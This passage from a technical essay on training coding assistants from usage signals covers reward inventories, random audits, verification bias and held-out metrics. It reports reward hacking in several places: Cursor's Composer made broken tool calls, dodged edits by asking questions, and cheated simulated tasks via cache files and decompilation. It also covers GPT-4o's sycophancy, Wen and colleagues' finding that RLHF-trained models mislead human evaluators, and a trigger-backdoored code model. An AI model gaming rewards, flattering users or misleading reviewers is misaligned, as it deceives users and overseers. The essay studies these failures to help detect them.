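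Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the invented scheme, a broken call would now earn −1, the same as a failure, so an honest attempt could never do worse on average than a broken one. Jackson and colleagues don't say how Cursor found the problem, but counting discarded examples by task difficulty would probably have shown it.

In the second, subtler case, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so it couldn't treat every question as a failure. But nothing in the reward would eventually make asking less attractive than editing, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward until the behavior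 stabilized, though it hasn't published the new formula.

Tab's silence, the broken tool calls and the clarifying questions each let a model avoid a negative reward. Cursor intended Tab's silence and chose the threshold for it, but created the other two by accident. An inventory should therefore record how each pipeline scores an output that doesn't attempt the task.

The edit rate was useful in the second case because it showed that something had changed, but a falling edit rate doesn't prove that the questions were unnecessary. For Composer 2, Cursor also separately tested how the model handles ambiguous prompts and whether it leaves code alone when the user only asks a question. Tests like these can help distinguish a sensible question from an evasive one.

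Attempts that exceed the maximum length raise a similar question. Some researchers have proposed leaving them out of training, since an unfinished attempt may be weak evidence of the approach's quality. Cursor reports that others got mixed results, and that one group found the rule made outputs grow too quickly, which would make sense if long failures went unpunished. Cursor saw no benefit from the rule in small trials and kept the overlong attempts.

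Discarding data can also hide failures directly. If the dashboard uses the same filtered records as training, failures that a model has learned to move into the discarded group disappear from both the dashboard and the training data.

### Launch decisions

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows one signal being optimized in two places.

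The first was the reward, to which the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT responses. Willison (2025), writing on his blog, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. If he is right, a chart of thumbs ratings that spans the update combines a period when they were not used as a reward with one when training pushed them up.

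OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. A small example shows how a new term can do this. Suppose the primary signal takes 0.3 points off a flattering response, while the thumbs signal adds 0.4. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, flattery pays when:

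0.4w > 0.3(1 − w)

This happens once w exceeds 0.43. Below that weight the new term seems harmless, but other changes can still bring the model closer to the point where flattery gives a net benefit, so the inventory should include each term's weight.

The second place was the decision to launch. OpenAI ran an A/B test of the update on a small share of users. Its A/B tests use measures such as thumbs ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns. A model trained to get more thumbs-up should do well in a test that counts thumbs-up, so the ratings were no longer an independent check on the effects of the new reward.

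*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the update was chosen. Engineers made many versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

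The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. According to OpenAI, its offline tests generally looked good, but none of its deployment tests specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched HH despite testers' unease because users had reacted positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

Daily return visits thus helped to select this version. A business goal can also make them a target. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT sent employees a memo that included a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Once a product team has such a goal, it is safer to treat return visits as a target.

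OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process and promising to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception or personality, even when A/B results look good. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception evaluations mainly to track progress. An inventory should record which measures can block a release and which are only tracked, because a tracked measure offers little protection when a release can be approved on the strength of another.

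### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live use makes reward hacking a greater risk but also harder to get away with. They say that a model that cheats in simulated training just gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get work done, so each attempt to cheat in effect becomes a bug report.

Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and may then use tricks that work only in the simulation. Training on real sessions removes the difference between the two environments. Users can also object to faults that no benchmark covers. They complained almost immediately after the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

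But the argument depends on users' objections reaching the reward. In Cursor's first example, the data rule discarded the broken calls, no matter how much they may have annoyed users. In the second, the reward couldn't count an edit that Composer should have made but didn't. Cursor found the second problem by monitoring the model, and doesn't credit users with finding either problem.

Jackson and colleagues also write that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. That is true by definition, but it doesn't apply to reward hacking, which occurs when the reward fails to capture what users want.

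The GPT-4o case is harder to reconcile with the claim, because users in the A/B test before launch favored the faulty model on average. The complaints after launch came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal users. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, so user reactions had not been enough to stop that one either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had this fault.

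Timing also limits what users can report. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If Cursor releases a new version every five hours, a bug that users find a week later may come from a version more than 30 releases old. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, since users will then judge a complete result.

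Even an immediate objection may be mistaken. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, uses a judge to label senior software engineers' replies to an assistant during their daily work. The judge records whether each reply was positive or negative and, separately, whether it was fair. If the assistant followed its instructions correctly and the engineer still rejected the result, the label is negative but unreasonable. This keeps an unfair complaint from looking like a genuine failure, but developers now have to trust the judge, which belongs in the inventory too.

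Developers sometimes catch cheating in simulations, too. In one type of simulated task, Cursor removed a feature from a codebase and had the model rebuild it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor found and diagnosed both workarounds with automated monitoring tools, without waiting for a user to complain.

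The claim therefore holds for cheating that users notice, dislike and react to in time, as long as the pipeline keeps their reactions. It is weakest for output that pleases users but serves them badly, and usage signals are already poor at revealing such failures.

### A filled-in inventory

GitHub's next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature that predicts the programmer's next change, provide an example with an entry of every kind. GitHub describes these parts of the process:

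| Place | What GitHub does | What this favors |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A large reasoning model grades suggested edits | Edits that meet the grader's criteria, including changes that are easy to read |
| Training data | Language-model graders remove ambiguous or low-signal examples; developers add examples where the right action is no edit | Cases that the graders consider clear, and more restraint |
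| Display | Developers tune the thresholds for showing a suggestion | Suggestions that seem likely to be useful |
| Launch | A/B tests compare the most promising candidates | Higher acceptance, fewer hidden suggestions and shorter delays |

The launch entry shows that the acceptance rate is a target, but user acceptance doesn't appear in the description of the reward. Someone who checked only that description might take the rate for an independent measure.

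GitHub's release figures also resemble those for Cursor Tab. In May 2025, GitHub's new model showed 18.8 percent fewer suggestions with a 23.2 percent higher acceptance rate. In November, it showed 24.5 percent fewer with a 26.5 percent higher rate. If usage was comparable, the number of accepted suggestions stayed level in May (0.812 × 1.232 = 1.00) and fell by about 4 percent in November (0.755 × 1.265 = 0.96). The April release showed 17.9 percent more suggestions with a 10 percent higher acceptance rate, which implies about 30 percent more accepted suggestions. All three releases raised the acceptance rate, but only April's substantially increased the number of accepted suggestions.

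Users had complained about too many suggestions before the May release, and they hid fewer afterward, so showing fewer suggestions may have been what they wanted. The acceptance rate alone can't show whether it was.

Testing more candidates also raises the chance that one passes by luck. GitHub tested nearly thirty over the summer, found none good enough to replace the May model, and then released a later one in November. Suppose a company compares thirty candidates that are no better than the current model, and each has an independent 2.5 percent chance of looking significantly better by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975^30, or 53 percent, so a launch record should include the losing candidates. The 53 percent is not an estimate of GitHub's own error rate, because GitHub rejected its summer candidates and doesn't say how many reached an A/B test.

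### The inventory checklist

For each product, developers should go through the following points and record a date and a responsible person for every answer:

1. List every term in the reward, with its weight and the date it was added. Include behavior penalties and length limits.
2. For each term based on user behavior, write down how an event becomes a label, which model or person judges it, and how long the system waits for a reaction.
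3. List every rule that removes, masks or down-weights training examples. Count what each rule removes for every model version and type of task.
4. Work out the reward for not attempting the task: staying silent, asking a question, making an invalid call or running out of space. Compare it with the average reward for an honest attempt at a hard task.
5. Find every rule that decides whether, when and in what form users see an output. Look in the editor or app and on the server as well as in the model's training.
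6. Report the number of opportunities, suggestions shown and suggestions accepted beside every acceptance rate, along with the amount of code accepted.
7. List the measures that decide which version is released. Record how many candidates were compared, which measures can block a launch, and who can overrule them.
8. Add settings that staff tune by hand and any business goals that depend on a usage signal.
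9. Check whether the tests used before release share a judge, scoring instructions or data with the reward.
10. Mark each signal as a training target, a selection target, both or neither. If nobody can establish its status, treat it as a target.
11. Update the list whenever a reward, filter, threshold or launch rule changes, and mark the date on the signal's chart.

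## Measuring how much a signal still reveals

An inventory shows which signals training or selection has pushed upward, but not how much diagnostic value each has lost. To measure that loss, developers have to determine which sessions actually failed, including those in which the user gave no sign of trouble, and compare how well the signal identifies failures before and after training.

Suppose a coding assistant handles 10,000 sessions a week, and developers flag every session where the user rejects its output. Before training on acceptance, 10 percent of sessions fail. Users reject the output in 60 percent of the failed sessions and 20 percent of the good ones. After training, 8 percent of sessions fail, and users reject the output in 15 percent of the failed sessions and 10 percent of the good ones.

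| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Failed sessions | 1,000 | 800 |
| Failed sessions with a rejection | 600 | 120 |
| Good sessions with a rejection | 1,800 | 920 |
| All sessions with a rejection | 2,400 | 1,040 |
| Recall (share of failures flagged) | 60% | 15% |
| Precision (share of flagged sessions that failed) | 25% | 11.5% |
| Failures without a rejection | 400 | 680 |

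Rejections fall by more than half, from 24 to 10.4 percent of sessions, while failures fall by only a fifth. The model has improved, but much less than the dashboard suggests. Before training, a rejected session was 2.5 times as likely to be a failure as a session drawn at random. Afterwards, it is only 1.4 times as likely.

The dashboard does show that the link between rejection and quality has changed. At the old false-alarm rate, users would reject about 20 percent of sessions even if none failed, but the rejection rate is 10.4 percent. The dashboard doesn't show how the link changed. Rejection could have become a better signal, because the rate would also be about 10.4 percent if 8 percent of sessions failed, recall had stayed at 60 percent and false alarms had dropped to about 6 percent. To tell these situations apart, somebody has to read sessions that users did not reject.

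### Why reviewing flagged sessions hides the loss

The easiest way to check a signal is to read the sessions it flags, since failures are more common there. In the example, reviewers who read every rejected session would find 600 failures a week before training and 120 afterwards, and could report an 80 percent drop. They would also calculate a recall of 100 percent both times, because they would know only about the failures the signal flagged.

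Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely to receive the definitive examination, and researchers calculate the test's accuracy from the examined patients alone. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that the test then appears to catch a larger share of sick patients, and to clear a smaller share of healthy ones, than it really does.

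*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* gives a hypothetical example. Doctors screen 500 patients for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which confirms cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 percent. But if the biopsied patients are typical of their groups, about 67 patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, so the scan detected only 57 percent of cancers.

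Even researchers trained to avoid this mistake often make it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 that found unrecognized verification bias in 26 percent of them. Another review found the bias in 54 percent of 112 studies in major medical journals.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a more general problem in AI products, where a system is failing while every deployed measure looks normal. People discover such a failure by adding a new monitor, seeing the harm it causes, or examining the outputs directly. Bajaj, an independent researcher, classified 53 percent of 36 public incidents as silent in this sense. The percentage can't be applied to AI failures in general, because the list leaves out failures that nobody noticed.

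### The random audit

A random audit avoids verification bias because the signal has no influence on which sessions people review. It can run as follows:

1. Fix the definition of the flag and the definition of a failure in writing.
2. Draw sessions at random from everything the assistant did in the period, before any filter or cleaning rule removes records. Include sessions in which the assistant stayed silent or made a broken tool call.
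3. Hide the usage signals, the model version and any automatic verdict from the reviewers.
4. Have the reviewers judge each session, with enough time to run the code or check the facts.
5. Join the verdicts to the signals and calculate recall, precision and the false-alarm rate.
6. Do this before training starts, after each release and at regular dates in between, with the same instructions every time.

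The order of the first two steps matters because developers who adjust the flag after seeing the verdicts can fit it to the audited sessions, making its recall look better than it is. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), a paper on proving how many relevant items a selection procedure misses, likewise provides guarantees only if the procedure is fixed before anyone looks at the audit labels.

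*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a blind review of AI judges that look for agents doing more than the user asked. The human reviewer saw the conversation from the agent's side and the judge's scoring instructions, but not the judge's verdict or the agent's name. For one judge, the human agreed on 7 of 10 cases. All three disagreements arose because the agent had edited a file while answering a question, but had changed only comments or documentation. Such disagreements are about what counts as a failure. If a team settles them differently in March and in June, its measured recall will change for reasons unrelated to the model.

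Blinding is harder with usage data because the user's reaction is often part of the conversation. A reviewer who reads "this still gets leap years wrong" knows what the user thought. If developers cut the transcript off before that message, the reviewer may not know what the user wanted. A reasonable compromise is for the reviewer to record a verdict on the shortened transcript before reading the rest, then note any change of mind in a separate field. Developers can then calculate the recall of complaints from the blind verdict.

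Reviewers' standards can also drift between audits. To detect this, developers can mix sessions from earlier audits into each new audit without telling the reviewers. If the old sessions receive harsher verdicts than they did the first time, some of the apparent rise in failures comes from stricter reviewing.

### How many sessions to review

The number of sessions a team needs to sample depends on what it wants to learn. If it only wants to see at least one example of a failure that affects 1 percent of sessions, 299 random sessions give it a 95 percent chance. The chance of missing the failure in n sessions is 0.99^n, which drops below 5 percent when n exceeds log 0.05/log 0.99, or 298.1. For a failure that affects one session in 1,000, the team needs 2,995 sessions.

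Estimating recall requires reading far more sessions, because only the failed ones count towards it. With a failure rate of 2 percent, 5,000 random sessions contain about 100 failures. If the signal flagged 30 of them, the estimated recall is 30 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 22 to 40 percent. Reading all 5,000 sessions at ten minutes each takes more than 800 hours.

Even if each audit finds only 50 failures, chance can't plausibly explain a collapse like the one in the example, where recall falls from 60 percent before training to 15 percent afterwards. Smaller declines are much harder to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 60 to 50 percent, a team would need nearly 400 failures in each audit, or about 4,000 random sessions when 10 percent of them fail. If the audits show no significant change, they may have been too small to detect one.

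### Sampling flagged and unflagged sessions at different rates

A team can save effort by reviewing a larger share of the flagged sessions than of the unflagged ones, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. The example after training has 1,040 flagged sessions and 8,960 unflagged ones. If reviewers read a random quarter of the flagged sessions (260) and a random tenth of the unflagged ones (896), they will find, on average, 30 failures among the flagged sessions and 68 among the unflagged ones.

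The raw counts give a recall of 30/98, or 31 percent, which is twice the true value because of a milder form of the same verification bias. Simple inverse-probability weighting corrects this. Each flagged session in the sample stands for 4 sessions and each unflagged one for 10, so the estimated totals are 120 failures in flagged sessions and 680 in unflagged ones. Recall is therefore 120/800, or 15 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 11 to 20 percent. The team reviewed 1,156 sessions, and would have needed about 2,200 to get the same precision from a plain random sample.

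Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, worked out the statistics for a closely related design. They wanted to know how well an algorithm finds certain patients in electronic health records. In their design, doctors or trained staff review the chart of every flagged patient and a random sample of the others. If a is the number of true cases among the flagged patients, N the number of unflagged patients, m the number of those whose charts are reviewed and c the number of cases found there, then:

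Estimated recall = a/(a + cN/m)

In their simulations, the uncorrected calculation overestimated recall by 13 percentage points on average. The corrected one was off by about half a point.

The corrected estimate can still be very imprecise. Tang and colleagues tested the design on breast cancer patients whose complete charts had already been reviewed, so they knew the true recall. Of 2,503 patients, 108 had a recurrence within three years of diagnosis, and the algorithm found 63 percent of those recurrences. Recall estimates from repeated samples of 125 unflagged charts ranged from about 45 to 87 percent. Each sample contained only about two missed recurrences on average, and each missed recurrence is multiplied by 19 in the estimate. A team that audits a fairly reliable signal for a rare failure will have the same problem.

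Recall can be below 100 percent even when a sample contains no missed failures. If reviewers find no failures in 300 random unflagged sessions, the failure rate among unflagged sessions could still plausibly be as high as 1 percent (roughly 3 divided by the number of sessions reviewed). With 9,000 unflagged sessions, that would mean up to 90 missed failures. If the flagged group contained 120 failures, the team can only say that recall is probably at least 120/210, or 57 percent.

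Whether to review more flagged or unflagged records depends on where the labeling errors are. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) compared an AI model's labels for LinkedIn data with the verdicts of people who read the records blind. After an audit of 650 records, it attributed about 91 percent of the resulting bias (interval 57 to 99 percent) to records the model had missed, so its method sends the next round of review to unflagged records. In a simulation where the labeler made random mistakes, most of the bias came from false alarms, and the method could favor flagged records instead.

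More refined sampling schemes seem to help little. Tang and colleagues also tried using a pilot sample to identify which unflagged patients were most likely to be missed cases, then concentrated the remaining reviews on them. In simulations this cut the error by only about 4 percent, even when the risk scores were informative, and on the real data it brought no consistent gain. Simple random samples from the two groups are good enough for a first audit.

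### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

All these calculations assume that the reviewers are right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model for human approval, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also makes its mistakes harder for people to recognize.

The experiments used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult puzzle. Each question-answering model was trained with one of two reward models. One was specific to the task and based on human evaluations of similar arguments. The other was general and based on users' preferences between chatbots. For programming, a solution earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, which resembled the simple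 checks people had written in a pilot study.

The researchers then drew 250 questions at random for each task and showed people outputs from before and after training, without saying which was which. The 35 question-answering evaluators had the passage and three minutes per item. The 10 programming students had ten minutes and could write their own tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

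| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last row covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training. If we treat the evaluators' disapproval as a signal of failure, its recall for these items fell from 59 to 35 percent, from 53 to 30 percent, and from 70 to 52 percent. A shift towards harder items can't explain these drops, because each one compares the same items before and after training.

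The programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, yet 90 percent of them made more errors than before. Incorrect programs from the trained model were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and they often passed all three to five tests a student wrote. Those from the original model usually failed the first test. In question answering, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

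### A challenge to the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found serious problems. During training, the question-answering model received only the start of each story, and they estimate that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened texts didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the story. The question-answering model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could only assess whether an argument sounded good. In the programming task, the length limit cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

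They then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward hacking disappeared. In the original setup, accuracy had stayed around 50 percent. When they again shortened the stories for the language model and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Even then, the reward did not rise at the expense of accuracy. Chandna and colleagues tested only this setting and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

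*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. The team argues that many companies also have to shorten texts during training, and that it deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real people don't have time to check long documents.

The critique makes the table's percentages a poor forecast for a well-built training pipeline, but it does less to weaken the result that matters for usage signals. In the flawed experiment, the reward depended on how convincing an output was and could not depend on whether it was correct. Acceptances often have the same defect, since a programmer may press tab to accept code before running any test, and a patient may have no way to check an answer about a drug. Chandna and colleagues themselves distinguish user feedback from feedback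 by paid annotators, and say that optimizing user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes as users

If users and reviewers both miss failures because the output is polished, a random audit will overstate recall. Suppose that after training, reviewers in the coding example recognize 90 percent of the failures that users rejected but only half of those that users let pass. They will find 108 of the 120 rejected failures and 340 of the 680 others. Measured recall will then be 24 percent instead of 15, and the measured failure rate will be 4.5 percent instead of 8. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes the same general problem in medicine, where an imperfect reference standard can bias every accuracy figure calculated from it.

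The opposite mistake, marking a good session as a failure, matters most when failures are rare. If 2 percent of 5,000 sessions fail and reviewers wrongly mark 2 percent of the good ones as failures, they will report about 100 real failures and 98 false ones. The estimated recall then lies about halfway between the signal's true recall and its false-alarm rate. A second, independent reading of every session marked as a failure removes most of these errors with little extra work, but it can't recover failures that the first reviewer missed.

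To catch more of those, reviewers need evidence that users lacked. For question answering, Wen and colleagues got their correct answers from groups of three to five people working without a time limit. For programming, they used an average of 34 tests per problem. A useful audit should be closer to that standard than to the ten-minute check. For the date function in the first section, a reviewer could run a prepared set of leap-year tests. Reading many sessions quickly narrows the confidence interval, but the interval doesn't account for errors the reviewers share.

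AI judges are attractive replacements because they are cheap enough to run on every session. But they give higher scores to certain features, and training can exploit this, as in Wahi's case of the prompt that won approval by using a judge's preferred vocabulary. Adding another judge helps less than it would if the two made independent mistakes. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which come from rival companies, to judge whether summaries were supported by their source articles. The two models agreed 89 percent of the time, while human raters agreed only 73 percent of the time. None of the language models tested matched the human labels more than about 74 percent of the time. Two judges that were each right 74 percent of the time and made independent mistakes would agree in only 62 percent of cases. Errors in the human labels may explain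 some of the gap between 62 and 89 percent, but Gehrmann concludes that the models rely on similar features.

Rechecking only the cases where two judges disagree can also hide the errors they share. *VeriCUA* (2026) used an AI verifier to check the official labels of 814 recorded runs by agents that operate a computer. The verifier contradicted the label in 81 runs, and a model from a different family judged those again without seeing the earlier verdicts. This is a sensible way to settle disagreements, but it would miss any run where the verifier agreed with a wrong label.

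Before using an AI judge in an audit, developers should compare it with careful human review on a random sample that includes sessions the judge passed. How large the sample needs to be depends on its purpose. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* used ten cases per judge and describes this as a check for serious miscalibration that can't tightly bound the error rate. Developers should repeat the comparison after each round of training, since a judge that did well on the old model's mistakes may do badly on the new model's.

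### Planted failures

Developers can also test a signal or a reviewer by inserting failures they already know about. They can take working code, introduce a bug and put the result among the sessions awaiting review. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 such bugs, they are probably missing real ones too. To test a usage signal, developers can give the same code to paid testers in a copy of the product and count how many reject it. Doing this to customers without telling them could leave the bugs in their software.

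Planted failures make it practical to study rare problems. A hundred planted failures provide as many examples as 5,000 random sessions with a failure rate of 2 percent. The correct verdict is also known in advance, so the result doesn't depend on a reviewer who may be mistaken.

However, injected faults can't show how often the assistant fails, because the developers choose how many to inject. They also cover only the kinds of failure someone thought of. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), which scored an AI auditor partly on datasets with injected faults, concludes that recall depends on both the auditor and the material. Recall changed with the model that did the reading, the rules it was given and how severe a finding had to be to count.

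Training also changes which failures remain. A model trained on acceptance makes fewer of the mistakes that users notice, but a bug planted by an engineer may be one that users would notice. Wen and colleagues found a difference between planted and remaining failures using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used a probe on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when it saw a trigger, and it separated these programs from correct ones almost perfectly. A similar probe did little better than guessing on incorrect programs from the model trained for approval.

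Planted failures are therefore more informative when testers miss them. If testers accept most of the planted bugs, acceptance is a poor safeguard against bugs of that kind. If they reject nearly all of them, developers still need the random audit to find out whether users reject the failures that the trained model produces. Developers can make the test harder by planting failures that audits found in sessions users had accepted, and by replacing these after each release with examples from the newest model.

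## Keeping some metrics out of training

Careful audits take too much work to repeat for every new version of a model, so developers also need simpler measures that training hasn't distorted. They can use held-out metrics, which are measures of quality that they keep out of training. They calculate these metrics for each version, but they don't put them in the reward, use them to select training data or tune settings to raise them.

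A held-out metric can still mislead a team if it has the same errors as the training signal. For example, a team might train on acceptance and hold out persistence after 30 seconds. Code that looks right but isn't will usually still be there after 30 seconds, because the programmer hasn't run it yet. Training that produces more such code raises both metrics, so the model appears to have improved when it hasn't.

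### Choosing measures with different errors

The earlier bell-curve example can show how much shared errors matter. The signal in that example was quality plus noise, and keeping the top 1 percent of outputs by signal raised average quality and average noise by about 1.9 each. If a held-out metric also equals quality plus noise of the same size, and its noise has correlation ρ with the signal's noise, then selection raises the metric's noise by about 1.9ρ on average and the metric as a whole by about 1.9 + 1.9ρ.

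| Correlation between the errors (ρ) | Rise in quality | Rise in the held-out metric | Metric's correlation with quality among the kept outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.30 |

Before selection, the metric's correlation with quality is 0.71 in every row. If its errors are independent of the signal's, the metric still measures the average improvement correctly and separates good outputs from bad ones fairly well. It loses as much diagnostic value as the signal if their errors are identical.

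Developers can rarely calculate ρ, but they can consider what users knew when they reacted. A measure based on later or better information is less likely to repeat their mistakes. For a coding assistant, the main candidates are:

| Measure | Failures it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Build and test results | Code that looks right but doesn't run or gives wrong answers | Tests cover only part of what the user wanted |
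| Reverts and later bug fixes | Faults that appear after the user has accepted the code | Slow, and people change code for many other reasons |
| Audited correctness | Wrong outputs that users believed | Expensive, and reviewers can share users' mistakes |
| Delayed surveys | Code or advice that users later regretted | Few people answer, and some never noticed the fault |
| Behavior rates, such as how often the model edits, asks or refuses | New habits | A change can be good or bad |

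Developers often train coding agents to pass tests, so test results may already be a training target. Developers can still hold out some tests, as Wen and colleagues did in their programming experiment. Using the held-out tests, Wen and colleagues found that the rise in human approval didn't reflect better programs.

To use reverts and bug fixes as metrics, developers need to record which lines the assistant wrote and which version wrote them. They also need to give every version the same waiting period, because newer versions have had less time to accumulate bug fixes. If that period is 30 days, bug fixes are better for checking a month of training than for approving a single release.

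Behavior rates are available immediately and don't require anybody to judge an output. Even a crude one can be useful. For example, the edit rate of Cursor's agent Composer revealed the agent's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits, which the reward didn't capture.

Jackson and colleagues then changed the reward to stabilize this behavior. A steady edit rate is now weaker evidence that the model is working well, because it was part of what the developers were aiming for.

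The same team's A/B test of an improved Composer 1.5 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether a metric is independent of training. Edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13 percent. Both results are encouraging, but the reward also comes from users' responses, and Jackson and colleagues don't say whether it includes either measure. If it does, the test shows that training improved a measure it was optimizing.

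Developers can hold out evidence as well as scores. OpenAI says it does not give its automated graders the model's reasoning during training, so they can't directly reward reasoning that merely looks good.

### Training on a test or rejecting models that fail it

Developers who refuse to release a model that fails a held-out test are selecting for models that pass it, as they would be if they trained on the test. But refusing release may do much less damage to the test's usefulness, according to an argument debated among alignment researchers.

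A hypothetical company has a long list of ideas for training a model, but only 10 percent of them produce a good one. It also has a test that 90 percent of good models pass and 90 percent of bad models fail. However, a tiny change to the weights of a bad model that fails will produce a model that passes but is still bad.

In the first strategy, the company trains a model without using the test, discards the model if it fails, and tries another idea. Of every 100 models, 9 of the 10 good ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 bad ones. So half of the passing models are good, compared with 10 percent of all models. On average, the company needs between five and six training runs to get a model that passes.

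In the second strategy, the company's training objective includes a penalty for failing the test. Training then tends to change a bad model only slightly, so that it passes the test but is still bad. Nearly every model passes, and the share of good ones stays at about 10 percent. This figure is less certain than the 50 percent because it depends on how training changes the weights, while the 50 percent follows from the assumptions by arithmetic.

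The first strategy's advantage depends on the test having no influence on how the company makes its models. But developers look at earlier scores, build on the ideas that did well and try to get the highest score they can. This repeated selection can also overfit the test. The difference between the strategies is therefore one of degree, since selection is usually a much weaker form of optimization than adjusting billions of weights to pass.

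The calculation also assumes that each idea succeeds or fails independently, but ideas from the same company are likely to share the same flaws. In the extreme case, there is a 10 percent chance that all of the ideas produce good models and a 90 percent chance that none do. If the first model passes, it has a 50 percent chance of being good. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is only 10 percent, and after two failures and a pass it is about 1 percent. Interpreting a pass therefore requires knowing how many models failed before it. A company that keeps trying until something passes ends up with a good model 10 percent of the time, the same as if it had never used the test.

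A different reply is that some tests do more good in training. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing model is good are:

Odds after the test = odds before the test × (pass rate of good models / pass rate of bad models)

In the first strategy, the odds that a model is good are 1 to 9 before the test, and good models are 9 times as likely to pass as bad ones, so a model that passes has even odds of being good. Training on the test can push that ratio down to 1, so that passing no longer helps distinguish good models from bad ones. But it may also teach the model something useful. If it raised the share of good models from 10 to 60 percent, the company would do better than with the first strategy and would need only one training run. Rejecting failures also helps less when the test is weak. If only 1 percent of models are good and they are just twice as likely to pass as bad ones, rejecting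 failures raises the share of good models to only 2 percent.

This reply refutes the rule that developers should never train on a good measure, but it also shows what they lose by doing so. Even if training on the test raised the share of good models to 60 percent, the other 40 percent would still be bad, and the test could no longer identify them. A team that wants both a better model and a way to find its failures should train on some measures and use the rest only for checking. Plentiful measures with well-understood faults are better suited to training than measures that reveal failures users don't notice, which are more valuable for checking.

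### How repeated looks weaken a held-out metric

Even a metric that never enters the reward can influence the model through launch decisions. Suppose a team tests 20 candidates, each with a true success rate of 50 percent, on 1,000 held-out tasks. The standard error of each score is 1.6 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 3 points too high on average. The team then releases the top-scoring candidate, builds the next 20 from it, and repeats the process. At one new version every five hours, Cursor would use its pre-release evaluation suites about 1,750 times a year.

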